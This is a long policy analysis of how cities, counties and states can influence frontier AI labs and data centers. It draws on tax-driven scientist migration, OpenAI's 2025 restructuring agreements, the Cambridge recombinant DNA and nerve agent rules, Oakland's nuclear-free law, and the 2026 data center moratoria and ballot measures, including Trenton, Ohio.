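If a tax lowered scientists' after-tax income, more of them would leave California for other states and fewer would come. Moretti and Wilson calculate that a 1 percent change in after-tax income changes a state's number of star scientists by 0.4 percent a year for as long as the tax difference lasts. After a 1 percent fall, a state with 1,000 star scientists would lose about four a year, or roughly 40 over a decade. Star scientists move often anyway, and in 2006, 6.5 percent of them, or 65 in every 1,000, changed states.

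Several checks support the view that taxes affected migration. Migration changed only after taxes did. Corporate taxes affected scientists at private companies but not those at universities or in government, as one would expect if taxes were the cause. The results also held when Moretti and Wilson allowed for anything else that changed in a given state in a given year.

But Moretti and Wilson also cite two earlier studies that found no migration in response to "millionaire taxes" in California and New Jersey, and one on inventors that found smaller effects than theirs. Their own data end before the AI boom, and the pay of today's AI researchers could make them more or less likely to move. A higher-paid researcher saves more by moving to a state without income tax, but a lab that badly wants her to stay can raise her pay to cover the difference.

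Taxes do not explain the overall pattern of where scientists work. As many star scientists moved from Texas to California as from California to Texas, although Texas has no income tax and California's average rate for a taxpayer at the 99th percentile was 8.1 percent in 2010. Taxes do drive some people away, as Peterson says, but the losses are gradual, and the advantages of a cluster as strong as the Bay Area's can outweigh them for decades.

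Whether leaving would reduce a lab's taxes also depends on how the tax is designed. When a company operates in several states, many of them now tax its income based only on the share of its sales made there. Moving staff doesn't change a company's corporate tax bill in such a state, and Moretti and Wilson found that corporate tax in these states had no effect on where star scientists moved. California has used this method for most companies since 2013. If Alder moved its researchers to Texas and kept its Californian customers, its California corporate tax would barely change, but it would owe less under a tax on payroll or office space.

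Some of the movement happens within companies. Among firms with research operations in several states, a 10 percent rise in the share of profit a firm keeps after a state's corporate tax raised that state's share of the firm's star scientists by 0.7 percentage points. A city worried about losing a lab should therefore watch where the lab hires as well as whether it announces a departure.

### What moves when a company leaves

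News reports often say that a company has "left" a state when it has moved only one of several things.

| What moves | What the move takes | What the old location loses |
|---|---|---|
| Legal domicile | Paperwork and usually a shareholder vote | The state's say over the company's internal governance |
| A founder's home | One household | Tax on the founder's income or wealth |
| Headquarters | Some executives and a new official address | Some jobs, and authority that depends on the headquarters |
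| Research staff | Hundreds or thousands of households, plus the benefits of the cluster | Payroll, office rents and jurisdiction over research done there |

A company's state of incorporation and official address may reveal little about where its staff work. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives Delaware as the state of incorporation and lists the principal executive offices at a San Francisco address marked "PMB", the usual abbreviation for a private mailbox. Anthropic could change either without relocating its researchers.

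Elon Musk's companies have made more of these moves than most. In May 2020, Alameda County kept Tesla's California car factory closed under its pandemic order. Musk threatened to move Tesla's headquarters out of the state and reopened the factory in defiance of the order. The county soon reached an agreement with the company. Tesla moved its headquarters to Austin in 2021, but the factory stayed, and in 2023 the company opened a global engineering headquarters in Palo Alto. It moved its legal domicile from Delaware to Texas only in 2024.

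Musk had moved to Texas by the end of 2020. Yet when he started the AI company xAI in 2023, he incorporated it in Nevada, hired researchers in the Bay Area and then built its main data center in Memphis. In 2024 he announced that SpaceX and the social network X would move their headquarters to Texas. X closed its San Francisco office but moved many of the staff elsewhere in California, to San Jose and Palo Alto.

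A city can lose out even when its region does not, as San Francisco did when it lost X's office. A lab that disliked a San Francisco tax could move to Oakland or Palo Alto and keep nearly all its researchers and the benefits of being near other AI companies. The difficulty of leaving the region therefore protects California much more than it protects any one city there. Data center developers need land and power more than they need to be near similar companies, so they have fewer ties to a place and can threaten to build elsewhere.

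### Threats and what followed

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. That August, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, warned state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, that it could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Wiener replied that leaving would make no difference because the bill covered companies doing business in California wherever they were based.

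Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, so the warning was never tested. A year later he signed SB 53, which places lighter requirements on developers. It took effect in January 2026, and San Francisco's office leasing then rose towards its highest level in three decades. This shows that the labs will tolerate a light state law, but it is little evidence of what they would do under a heavy one.

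A lab's threat to leave can also influence policy, even if the lab would have stayed. Schragger (2009), in *Mobile Capital, Local Economic Regulation, and the Democratic City*, worries about government policy driven by "unaccountable and unelected economic actors". Legislators who weaken a bill because they fear a lab will leave have lost some control over the law.

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated public purpose) controlled by its nonprofit parent. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could object because they supervise nonprofits. In September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the state blocked the restructuring. The company said it had no plans to leave. Asianet Newsable, citing a later *Journal* report, said that by October chief executive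 Sam Altman had assured California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that the company would stay and expand.

In a Memorandum of Understanding dated October 27, 2025, OpenAI agreed to keep the headquarters of both its nonprofit and its new corporation in California. The state's attorney general relied on this and other commitments when he agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring. But the promise is subject to the boards' duties under Delaware law and to the nonprofit board's ability to advance its mission. The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before agreeing to move either headquarters out of the state. He can hire experts to review the plan at OpenAI's expense, but the memorandum gives him no express veto. It also sets no minimum number of researchers in California.

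*AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) lists commitments on safety and on who controls OpenAI, including that a committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model. California's memorandum includes the same power. Delaware asked for nothing about location. It obtained these commitments as OpenAI's legal domicile, without needing the company's staff to be there, so for some kinds of control, where a company is incorporated matters more than where its staff work.

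Neither state could easily gain the same influence over another lab. They had it because OpenAI began as a nonprofit and wanted to restructure, which they could oppose. Anthropic began as a public benefit corporation, so it had no nonprofit parent to restructure. San Francisco was not a party to either agreement, although the state court in its county would hear any dispute over California's agreement.

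California's proposed billionaire tax provides more evidence about whether founders would leave than about whether labs would. Proposition 40 would have taxed most of a billionaire's wealth, including shares in companies, once at 5 percent, according to Kaplow (2026), in *California voters defeat billionaire tax proposal that divided Democrats*. Opponents said it would drive the wealthy out. It would have applied to people who lived in the state on January 1, 2026, and around that date newspapers reported that Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, were moving companies that managed their personal interests out of California. Google kept its headquarters in Mountain View.

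Voters rejected the tax in November 2026. Political Wire's *California Voters Reject Billionaire Wealth Tax* (2026) quotes a report that technology and business executives had spent hundreds of millions of dollars against it, and CalMatters' *California voters reject Prop 40 billionaire tax* (2026) found that opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one. Anyone still in California after January 1 could no longer avoid the tax by moving, so some opponents could avoid it only by defeating the measure. Their spending therefore does not show that they could not have left easily before then.

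The union behind the proposal plans to try again in 2028, but the same voters approved a measure that makes such a tax much harder to enact, as ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026) reports. They also approved a tax on high incomes, according to LAist's *Tax the rich — sometimes* (2026). Such an income tax applies to well-paid researchers as well as founders. If Moretti and Wilson's estimates still hold, it will cause at most a few departures a year, which will be hard to notice among the people who would have moved anyway.

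## How did cities fare when they regulated hazardous research?

If a lab would rather comply than leave, a city can try to regulate the research itself. Cambridge, Massachusetts, regulated genetic engineering research and then chemical weapons research in the 1970s and 1980s, and both rules survived. But Cambridge voters rejected a ban on nuclear weapons work, and a federal court struck down a similar ban in Oakland, California.

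### Genetic engineering in Cambridge

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms, often to grow it in bacteria. In the mid-1970s, some of the scientists who developed the technique worried that it could produce a dangerous new microbe. When Harvard planned a special laboratory for this work in 1976, the Cambridge City Council held two hearings before overflowing crowds, on June 23 and July 7. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports that at the second hearing the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments requiring P3 or P4, the two strictest levels of physical containment. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, had set out these levels in guidelines released on the day of the first hearing.

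The council also wanted a review board. The city manager, James Sullivan, chose residents for it, including a structural engineer, a former mayor, a Catholic sister who worked for a hospital board, a public health nurse and a doctor who specialized in infectious diseases. In a letter for the City of Cambridge (1976), he explained that he had rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral members because the supporters and opponents would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He had also rejected a panel of scientists because the dispute had begun among scientists, and most of them already had a view.

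Cambridge's city manager, James Sullivan, asked a citizen review board only whether recombinant DNA research at the P3 containment level might harm public health in the city. The board could hire consultants, request laboratory plans and ask for reports from the biohazard committees at Harvard and MIT. After lengthy hearings, it recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with extra safeguards. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who wanted a ban, asked in January 1977 for another 90 days' delay and got 30, according to Dalton's *DNA, Eventually*. On February 7 the council passed an ordinance 9–0, with Vellucci in favor.

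The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) turned the NIH guidelines into local law. The NIH could enforce them only against institutions that took its money, whereas the city could enforce them against anyone doing such experiments there. The council added several requirements of its own:

- Each institution had to write a safety manual and train all its laboratory staff.
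- Its biohazard committee had to include technicians and at least one outsider whom the city's health board had approved.
- P3 experiments had to use specially weakened organisms, a standard called EK2.
- Institutions had to check whether the organisms were surviving in laboratory workers, and report any unusual illness to the city.
- Nobody could do experiments that needed stricter containment than P3 with EK2.

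A city committee reviewed proposals and visited laboratories. The fine was only $200 a day, but the health commissioner could also close the laboratory.

Every item on the list except the last is a condition. The council did not have to invent the technical rules, which would have been hard for a city of about 100,000 people. It slowed research mainly through the moratorium, which was extended twice and lasted seven months in total. A seven-month delay could erase a frontier AI lab's entire lead over the best open-weight model.

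Harvard responded by pushing for federal control of DNA standards. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* traces much of that push to the university's friction with Cambridge. Congress did not pass such a law, and Harvard carried on under the city's rules.

In November 1980 the council revived the review board to study commercial manufacturing, and in April 1981 it extended the rules to private industry. The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA* records a debate about whether laboratories had to be "totally and completely free" of rodents and insects. Vellucci worried about red ants and fruit flies. Daniel Hayes, the former mayor who chaired the review board, said nobody could get rid of every insect.

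Biogen, one of the first genetic engineering companies, set up in Cambridge in the early 1980s despite the city's ordinance. Kendall Square, the neighborhood beside MIT, later became one of the largest biotechnology clusters in the world. Cambridge Day, looking back after 50 years, writes that the debate "led to" this boom. That probably overstates the debate's effect, since the firms wanted to be near MIT and Harvard and might well have come without an ordinance. But companies knew in advance what Cambridge would require of them, which they could not know in a town that hadn't yet debated the issue. The rules clearly didn't drive the industry away, and they were still in force in 1993, when the city reissued them with a newer edition of the NIH guidelines.

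### Nerve agents under a Defense Department contract

The city's next dispute was over chemical weapons research for the federal government. Arthur D. Little (ADL), a research and consulting firm, signed contracts with the Defense Department in 1982 and 1983 to test small quantities of chemical warfare agents. It began the work in the fall of 1983, without several councilors' knowledge, at a new laboratory beside a highway and a few hundred feet from a residential neighborhood.

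Schmidt reported that state inspectors found "excellent safety practices" at the laboratory. The city's scientific advisers worried more about what would happen if those practices failed. They estimated that the laboratory might hold up to 300,000 lethal doses at a time and that the worst accident could kill 30 to 40 people within a mile, according to The Harvard Crimson.

In March 1984, Cambridge's health commissioner banned the testing, storage, transport and disposal of five chemical warfare agents in the city, including sarin, VX and mustard. He acted under a state law that lets local health authorities prohibit activities that "may result" in harm to residents. The research company Arthur D. Little sued. In *Arthur D. Little, Inc. vs. Commissioner of Health and Hospitals of Cambridge* (1985), a majority of the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court upheld the ban and rejected three arguments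 that the company's federal work overrode it.

ADL relied first on the federal government's constitutional power to wage war and provide for defense. The court replied that Cambridge's ban had at most a "speculative and indirect impact" on defense, because a crowded city was not uniquely suited to nerve agent research and the Defense Department could do the work elsewhere. ADL warned that other cities might copy Cambridge until the department had nowhere left to do it. The court found this too hypothetical and added that the department would always have its own bases.

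Second, ADL argued that federal statutes on chemical weapons left no room for local rules. But no statute required the research to happen in Cambridge, or even encouraged private firms to do it. Most of the provisions ADL cited bound only the Secretary of Defense. Only one restricted ADL's own testing, and it concerned experiments on human subjects.

The third argument rested on the contract itself. The court agreed that ADL could not obey both its contract and the city. But a contract is not a federal law, and if it counted as one, the department could exempt any firm from local health rules by signing a contract with it.

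The court also required little evidence from the city. ADL had to show that the ban had no conceivable justification, and the city won because the need for it was "fairly debatable". Justice Lynch dissented on this point, noting that the city had completed its studies only after imposing the ban, that they assumed larger quantities than ADL had promised to use, and that they described an accident as "unlikely but not impossible", which is true of accidents in almost any activity. He had a good case on the evidence, but he did not challenge the majority's reasoning about federal power.

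Cambridge won in court largely because its ban would not stop the research, only move it elsewhere. That usually weakens a local ban, but it made this one easier to defend. ADL said it would comply and that nobody would lose a job.

### Nuclear weapons in Cambridge and Oakland

In November 1983, a few months before the nerve agent ban, Cambridge voted on a much broader measure. The "nuclear free" question would have prohibited research, development, testing and production of nuclear weapons or their components in the city, with fines of up to $5,000 and up to 60 days in jail. Physics Today counted 31 American communities that had already declared themselves nuclear-free, mostly as statements of opinion, but only the Cambridge measure threatened weapons work already under way.

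The measure's main target was Draper Laboratory, which designed missile guidance systems. About 1,500 of its 1,800 employees worked on projects the measure would have affected. Only 180 of the 1,800 lived in Cambridge, so most of the people whose jobs were at stake could not vote on it.

Opponents of the Nuclear Free Cambridge measure first tried to keep it off the ballot. Draper's lawyers challenged the petition's signatures, and the council failed to pass a motion to submit the question to voters. The measure reached the ballot anyway. The Harvard Crimson's *Corporations Helped Halt Nuclear Free Cambridge* (1983) found that a group called Citizens Against Research Bans campaigned against it with $540,000, half of it from outside Massachusetts. Draper said it would leave the city if the measure passed, and the presidents of Harvard and MIT also publicly opposed it.

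In June, Draper's own poll found two-to-one support for the Cambridge initiative to halt nuclear-weapons development. In November the initiative lost by 17,331 votes to 11,667, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Initiative to halt local nuclear-weapons development fails in Cambridge, Mass* (1983). Opponents had raised about $31 for every vote against it. Nobody can say how much the money, the threat to leave and the university presidents each contributed to the swing, but a Draper vice-president thought the presidents had made liberal voters feel "less guilty" about voting no.

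Oakland's voters passed a nuclear-free law, Measure T, with 57 percent of the vote in November 1988. It banned nuclear weapons work, nuclear reactors and the storage of hazardous radioactive materials in the city, and it regulated the transport of those materials. It also stopped the city from investing in weapons makers or, with some exceptions, giving them contracts. The law applied to government agencies as well as private firms, and Navy and Army facilities surrounded the city. The Justice Department sued Oakland over the law in September 1989, the first time it had sued any of the more than 160 American cities and counties that had nuclear-free laws by then.

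Federal judge John Vukasin ruled against Oakland in April 1990 and issued his written opinion on August 23. Nevins's *The Constitutionality of Oakland's Nuclear Free Zone Ordinance* reports that Vukasin held that the ordinance interfered with the federal government's war powers and conflicted with federal laws on atomic energy and the transport of hazardous materials. Although he thought the practical interference would be small, he called the ordinance "so comprehensive, so complete, so all-encompassing" that it had to conflict with federal authority. He considered Cambridge's nerve agent ban a fairly narrow health rule, whereas Oakland's ordinance expressed general disapproval of nuclear weapons and aimed to change national policy. The city chose not to appeal and kept little more than its street signs and a rule about its investments in Treasury securities.

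Nevins finds part of the opinion thinly reasoned because Vukasin did not explain how the ordinance regulated nuclear safety, which federal law reserves to the federal government. In 1983 the US Supreme Court had let California block new nuclear plants until there was somewhere to store their waste, because the state gave cost as its reason. A city that gave an economic reason and did not restrict the Navy might have done better in court than Oakland.

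Some supporters of these laws disliked that kind of drafting. Michael Shuman, president of the Center for Innovative Diplomacy, complained in its *Bulletin of Municipal Foreign Policy* (1990) that lawyers had defended Oakland's ordinance as a local matter when everybody knew its supporters wanted to end the arms race. A Maryland court had recently upheld Baltimore's divestment from South Africa partly because it would have little effect there. "Must every municipal foreign policy prove its irrelevance to be legal?" he asked. Cities that want to influence AI development have the same problem, because a rule becomes easier to attack the more it changes what happens outside the city.

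### What made the difference

Cambridge had an advantage over Oakland because it used an existing health power to address a danger to the neighbors, and it confined its rule to that danger. It also regulated a contractor, ADL, that could do the work elsewhere, while Oakland tried to bind the government itself, and the Navy could not easily move its port. Neither federal involvement nor physical danger decided these cases by itself. ADL lost even though it was working for the Defense Department, and Oakland lost despite the radioactive materials on its streets.

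The two courts also started from different assumptions. The Massachusetts judges presumed that a local health rule was valid unless it clearly conflicted with federal law, while Vukasin began with federal supremacy over defense. Neither decision binds courts nationwide, so a city whose rule falls between those in the two cases would have trouble predicting how a court would rule.

A health justification can also fail if the city has promised to prove it. Oakland agreed to let a company develop a shipping terminal, then barred coal from the site. In *Oakland Bulk & Oversized Terminal, LLC v. City of Oakland* (2020), the Ninth Circuit upheld a finding that the city had broken its contract because it lacked substantial evidence of a substantial danger. Cambridge had only needed to show that the danger was debatable. A city negotiating with an AI developer should read the clause on future safety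 rules before signing.

### From nerve agents to AI models

If San Francisco's health officer tried to ban Alder's research the way Cambridge banned nerve agents, a judge might fairly ask what the ban did for residents' health, and decide that the city was really trying to set national policy, as Oakland had. A leak from ADL's laboratory would have killed people nearby, so sending the work elsewhere made Cambridge safer. But if one of Alder's models helped somebody attack a power grid, the victims could be anywhere, and San Franciscans would face much the same risk whether Alder had built the model on Market Street or in Austin.

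AI development is also much easier to move than experiments with bacteria. Cambridge's commissioner could stop an experiment by locking the laboratory where the bacteria were kept. Alder's chips are in Ohio, so if San Francisco forbade anyone to start a training run within the city limits, an engineer could use her laptop to start one from Oakland. If the city locked the office, many of the researchers could work from home.

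Some AI research resembles the older cases. If Alder opened a biology laboratory to test whether its model's instructions for growing a virus worked, San Francisco would have a physical hazard in the city and could borrow much of the Cambridge ordinance. But the borrowed rules would cover only the virus and the people handling it, not the model's training.

The city's best reply is that Alder's people still work in San Francisco, and its executives decide there when to start a training run and whether to release the result. Much of the Cambridge ordinance was also about people. It required training, a safety manual, an outsider on the committee and a way for staff to report violations to the city. If state law allowed it, San Francisco could require the same of Alder, wherever its chips are.

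The danger from recombinant DNA was not entirely local either. A new disease would have spread beyond Cambridge, though residents might have caught it first. The review board is also good evidence that ordinary residents can deal with a technical subject. Its members had scientists to advise them and federal guidelines to start from, and they took about four months to produce recommendations that the whole council could accept.

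This reply is a good argument for conditions but a poor one for a ban. Even conditions would be harder to enforce than they were in Cambridge, where an inspector could walk into a laboratory and look at the containment equipment. In San Francisco, an inspector would have to rely on Alder's records and what its staff told her. Alder's executives could also meet in another city to make a decision, which would be easier than moving a laboratory. But most of the employees who knew whether Alder had followed its safety manual would still work in San Francisco and could report violations to the city.

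## Can a town or county stop an AI data center?

A local government can control a data center more easily than research because a data center occupies a particular piece of land, and the developer usually needs local permission to build there. A town or county can often stop one if it acts before the developer has permits and the state lets the decision stand. Once the developer has valid permits and has spent money relying on them, the local government can rarely do more than negotiate.

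### From farmland to data center

Suppose a developer wants to build a data center for Alder on farmland in the Ohio county. The zoning code divides land into districts and lists what owners may build in each. If the list for that district includes data centers, officials have little room to refuse a plan that meets the written standards. Otherwise, the developer has to ask for a rezoning, which elected officials have wide discretion to refuse. In September 2025, the council of Harwood, North Dakota, approved a rezoning of 320 acres from agricultural to light industrial use so that the Texas company Applied Digital could build there, according to *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026).

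Many codes also have a middle category, the conditional use. The owner may build only after a board holds a hearing and finds that the project meets certain standards, and the board can attach conditions on noise, water or the distance from homes. The board needs evidence to refuse a project. It could turn down Alder's developer because the generators would be too loud for the school next door, but it would struggle to defend a refusal in court if its real reason was that nobody should build superintelligence.

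A council that has no rules for data centers can adopt a moratorium while it writes some. Birmingham, Alabama, did this on March 3, 2026, when its council voted unanimously for a 180-day pause on applications for data centers of 20 megawatts or more. Courts generally expect a moratorium to be temporary and the council to use the time for planning, so a moratorium is a poor way to keep data centers out permanently.

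Where state law allows it, residents can vote in a referendum on a council decision, such as a rezoning, or propose their own rule through an initiative. If voters put that rule in the city's charter, the council cannot repeal it without another public vote. Grove City, Ohio, now requires voter approval for any development that covers more than 50 acres, draws more than 20 megawatts or uses more than 500,000 gallons of water a day.

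These votes have limits. In Ohio, as in many states, voters can overturn a legislative decision like a rezoning but not an administrative one like a permit that follows existing rules. Opponents can also end up voting on a related question instead of the project itself. On December 1, 2026, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, voted on two ordinances authorizing up to $55 billion in bonds for a data center. As McCauley (2026) points out in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, these votes were on the financing and not directly on whether the company could build.

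A city that owns its water or electricity utility can also decline to extend service. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of a large data center called Project Blue, which needed annexation to get city water. The developer switched to an air-cooled design and continued under the county's rules, with electricity from a private utility. Most American towns have even less influence over electricity, because a private utility supplies it under state regulation, and some developers now build their own gas plants. A municipal utility may also have a legal duty to serve everyone in its territory on similar terms, which makes refusal easier outside the city limits than inside.

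### When it becomes too late

All these powers weaken once the developer has vested rights, which protect a project from rules adopted later. When a developer gets these rights varies by state. In Washington State, it gets them by filing a complete application for a building permit. In California, it normally must have obtained the permit and done substantial work in reliance on it.

Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, adopted new zoning rules for data centers in October 2026. On November 12, its planning commission voted 5–0 to approve a data center whose developers had filed their plans before the change. The chairman explained that the commission had to judge the application under the old ordinance (Giella, 2026, *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US*), so the new rules that objecting residents had won did not apply to it.

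Councils also choose to exempt such projects, probably in part to avoid lawsuits. Birmingham's moratorium left the old rules in place for two projects already seeking permits. Independence, Missouri, paused new applications but exempted a data center for the cloud company Nebius that was already under review.

The timing favors developers, who know about a project first and can ask officials to keep it quiet. *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the mayor of Harwood signed a nondisclosure agreement with Applied Digital in July 2025 and that, according to one resident, people in the town learned of the data center only about three weeks before construction began. *Before Breaking Ground*, a guide for local governments from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes a person who advises deciding "up front if you want them, where you want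 them" and on what conditions. That is sound advice, because a rule already in force applies to every later applicant, including one that negotiates in secret.

### Trenton, Ohio

Trenton, a city with about 8,200 registered voters between Cincinnati and Dayton, changed its zoning code in 2025 to allow data centers in an industrial district. The property company Prologis then planned one of nearly a million square feet, reportedly for Amazon Web Services, with a power demand of 250 megawatts. Giella gives this order of events:

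- From September 2025 the city approved the plans in stages. On December 16 it issued a zoning certificate, which Prologis calls a "formal determination" that the use was lawful.
- On April 29, 2026, a neighbor appealed against the approval of the site plan. The city went on issuing permits, by Prologis's account, and the appeal failed in June.
- On November 3, about 80 percent of voters approved Issue 17, a charter amendment that prohibits data centers with a power demand above 25 megawatts.
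- On November 9, lawyers for residents demanded that the city revoke the zoning certificate.
- On November 12, Prologis sued the city in federal court.

In July, residents of Trenton, Ohio, submitted a charter amendment to ban data centers, with 336 valid signatures. The council said they needed 820, a tenth of all registered voters. *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election Ballot* (Court News Ohio, 2026) explains that on September 1 the Ohio Supreme Court set the requirement at 128, a tenth of the votes cast in the last city election, and ordered the council to put the amendment on the ballot. Because turnout the year before had been low, the petition needed far fewer signatures. Later in September, the same court blocked a measure by residents of Wilmington, Ohio, to restrict data centers (Shakur, 2026, *Ohio Supreme Court blocks Wilmington data center ballot measure*).

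Prologis argues that Trenton's amendment cannot apply to its project, which has valid permits and on which it has spent more than $42 million. Ohio law seems to favor the company. In *Gibson v. City of Oberlin* (1960), the state's Supreme Court held that a city could not refuse a building permit because of a zoning change made after the owner applied. Prologis already has its permits. An 80 percent majority doesn't help the city much, because voters cannot take away constitutionally protected property rights by amending a city charter.

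The residents do have some arguments. Vested rights depend on valid permits, so they have reason to challenge the zoning certificate. Some courts also compare what a developer has spent with the project's full cost. At a rough $10 million per megawatt for the building and its power equipment, excluding chips, $42 million would be under 2 percent of the total. Even so, that is a lot of money to spend in reliance on a city's permission.

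The residents don't trust the city to make these arguments. On November 19 they asked to join the lawsuit, saying that Trenton and Prologis "share a common goal" (Nissley, 2026, *Trenton residents intervene to protect voter-approved data center ban after developer’s challenge*). The city says it will defend the amendment, but it approved the project, so its lawyers would have to argue against its own permits. Construction was continuing when Prologis sued (Knobel, 2026, *Prologis sues Trenton over voter-approved data center restrictions*), and a judge seems less likely to order the company to stop the longer the work goes on.

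Even if Prologis wins, the cap could keep out the next campus of this size, but it would not entirely rule out frontier training as state laws define it. An Nvidia H100 chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts with its share of cooling and other equipment, so 25 megawatts could run nearly 18,000 of them. At 40 percent of their peak speed, they would perform 10^26 operations in a little over five months. That is far too slow for a leading lab, but the cap applies to electricity, and the city has no rule about what the chips may compute.

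### Do local restrictions prevent construction?

One project can't show how often restrictions work. For *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (2026), Jason Miklian, a researcher at the University of Oslo, compiled a nationwide list of 2,191 data center projects from four public sources. He matched them by county with an inventory of local moratoria and other restrictions adopted between January 2017 and October 2026. The inventory has 603 restrictions in 445 counties. Local governments adopted 534 of those restrictions in 2026.

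Of those 445 counties, 256 had no recorded project. Their local governments were preparing for developers who had not yet come, or copying places where developers had already arrived. Still, restrictions were much more common in counties with a recorded project: 27 percent had one, compared with 10 percent of other counties. Counties tended to act soon after a project was announced. Miklian counted 33 first restrictions in the six months beginning with the announcement, nine in the next six months and 12 in the year after that.

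To see whether restrictions affected construction, he examined the 898 projects with a known county and announcement month. For 110 of them, a local government in the county had adopted a restriction within six months of the announcement. By October 2026, construction had started on 18 of these 110 projects (16 percent) and on 370 of the other 788 (47 percent).

Most of that gap has a dull explanation. Developers announced 86 of the 110 restricted projects in 2026, so they had ten months at most to break ground, and many data centers take longer than that with no opposition at all. Miklian therefore compared projects announced in the same month and allowed for their size:

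started = β × early restriction + γ × log(1 + megawatts) + δ × size unknown + announcement-month effect + error

"Started" is 1 if construction has begun and 0 if it hasn't, so β is the difference in the chance of a start between projects with and without an early restriction. Miklian's estimate is −7.89 percentage points, about a quarter of the original gap. The 95 percent interval runs from −16.75 to 1.99, which includes zero, so the data are consistent with either a substantial reduction in building or no effect.

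He had expected restrictions to work best where residents had organized beforehand. He found the reverse:

| Projects | Number | Construction started | Adjusted difference from unrestricted projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early restriction | 788 | 370 (47%) | – |
| Early restriction | 110 | 18 (16%) | −7.89 points |
| Early restriction, opposition recorded first | 71 | 17 (24%) | −1.35 points |
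| Early restriction, no opposition recorded first | 39 | 1 (3%) | −20.16 points |

The adjusted difference between the last two groups is 18.81 points, with an interval from 6.67 to 31.12, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But it does not show that protest helps developers. Miklian suggests that a permit application gives residents something definite to organize against, but by then the project may be safe from a moratorium that covers only new applications. If so, recorded opposition would tend to occur where projects were already well advanced, while councils that acted before anyone protested may have done so at an earlier stage of the project.

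That explanation is plausible and fits what happened in Birmingham and Independence, but it rests on only 39 projects. "No opposition recorded" also means just that none appeared in four databases with uneven coverage, all of which may have missed a protest by thirty people at a township hall.

The dates also cast doubt on whether the restrictions caused the cancellations. Developers cancelled 24 of the 110 restricted projects. The restriction came first in only eight of those cases, the cancellation came first in ten, and both came in the same month in six. A project can fail for lack of a grid connection or money while the council is still debating it, which makes the council's later vote look more effective than it was.

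Other problems could bias the estimate in the opposite direction. Miklian matched restrictions to projects by county, so a project in a city can count as restricted because of a township moratorium that doesn't apply there. He also counted the Nebius data center in Independence as restricted, though the city had expressly exempted it. Removing that project moves the estimate only to −8.76 points, and the interval still includes zero. But if many of the 110 projects were never subject to a restriction, the study would understate the effect of a binding one.

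Miklian states his findings more confidently in his abstract and introduction than his estimates justify. In the introduction, he writes that restrictions adopted in the first six months are more likely to halt construction than later ones. But his main comparison is between projects with an early restriction and all other projects, most of which had no restriction, and he found no clear difference. He also writes that counties were more likely to restrict projects if they bordered or shared opposition groups with counties that already had. His estimate for neighbors with a shared group is 5.76 points a month, but the interval, from −1.22 to 12.73, includes zero. The abstract also links access to local media with more successful resistance, but 11 of 82 counties with documented news coverage adopted a restriction in the following five months, compared with 10 of 82 without it.

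The evidence on when counties act is much stronger than the evidence on what their restrictions achieve. Another year or two of data should help, because most of the 2026 projects will have started, been canceled or moved by then. Whether local refusals affect AI development depends heavily on where the relocated projects go, which the study did not track.

### The votes of November 3, 2026

*Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports a count by Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers, including five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoria. They defeated 13 that would have helped or endorsed data centers, including four rezonings in Wilmington. Those four defeats gave Wilmington residents part of what the court had kept off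 the ballot. Voters had also favored limits in six earlier votes in 2026.

Miklian counts 42 questions and 42 defeats for data centers. The two totals are closer than they look:

| | Bonatesta, for Ballotpedia | Miklian |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions or opposition approved | 27 | 29 |
| Permissions or support defeated | 13 | 13 |
| Harwood, North Dakota | 1 | Not counted |
| Total | 41 | 42 |

Miklian included only questions specifically about data centers, which is probably why he left out Harwood, where the measure covered large developments of any kind. He also lists eight states to Ballotpedia's ten, so he seems to have dropped at least one other general measure and found a few restrictions that Ballotpedia did not count. In his abstract, he describes the result as the rejection of 42 "data center proposals", but 29 of the 42 were proposals to restrict or oppose data centers, and voters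 passed them. Rogelberg reports a third count, by Redbud Consulting, of 45 measures, with Harwood again the only exception.

Harwood, the one town that voted "for" data centers, is a weak exception. Its measure would have required an independent review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved a large project. Voters rejected it by 325 to 105. The measure would have applied to future projects but not to the Applied Digital site, where work had begun more than a year before. Greenwood reports that the mayor opposed it as too expensive for such a small city and objected to people treating the result as a referendum on data centers. A resident who disliked the town's data center could therefore reasonably have voted either way.

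The other 40 results are not a sample of American opinion either. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026), so they reached the ballot mostly where opponents had organized. Ohio alone had 21 of them. But the margins were too large for local organizing alone to explain. In Miklian's data, the restrictive side always got at least 60 percent of the vote, with a median of 77 percent. The opposition also crossed party lines. Of the 38 places he could match with the 2024 presidential results, 29 had voted Republican. In Ohio as a whole, 71 percent of people favored a temporary ban on new data centers, according to a university poll cited in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026).

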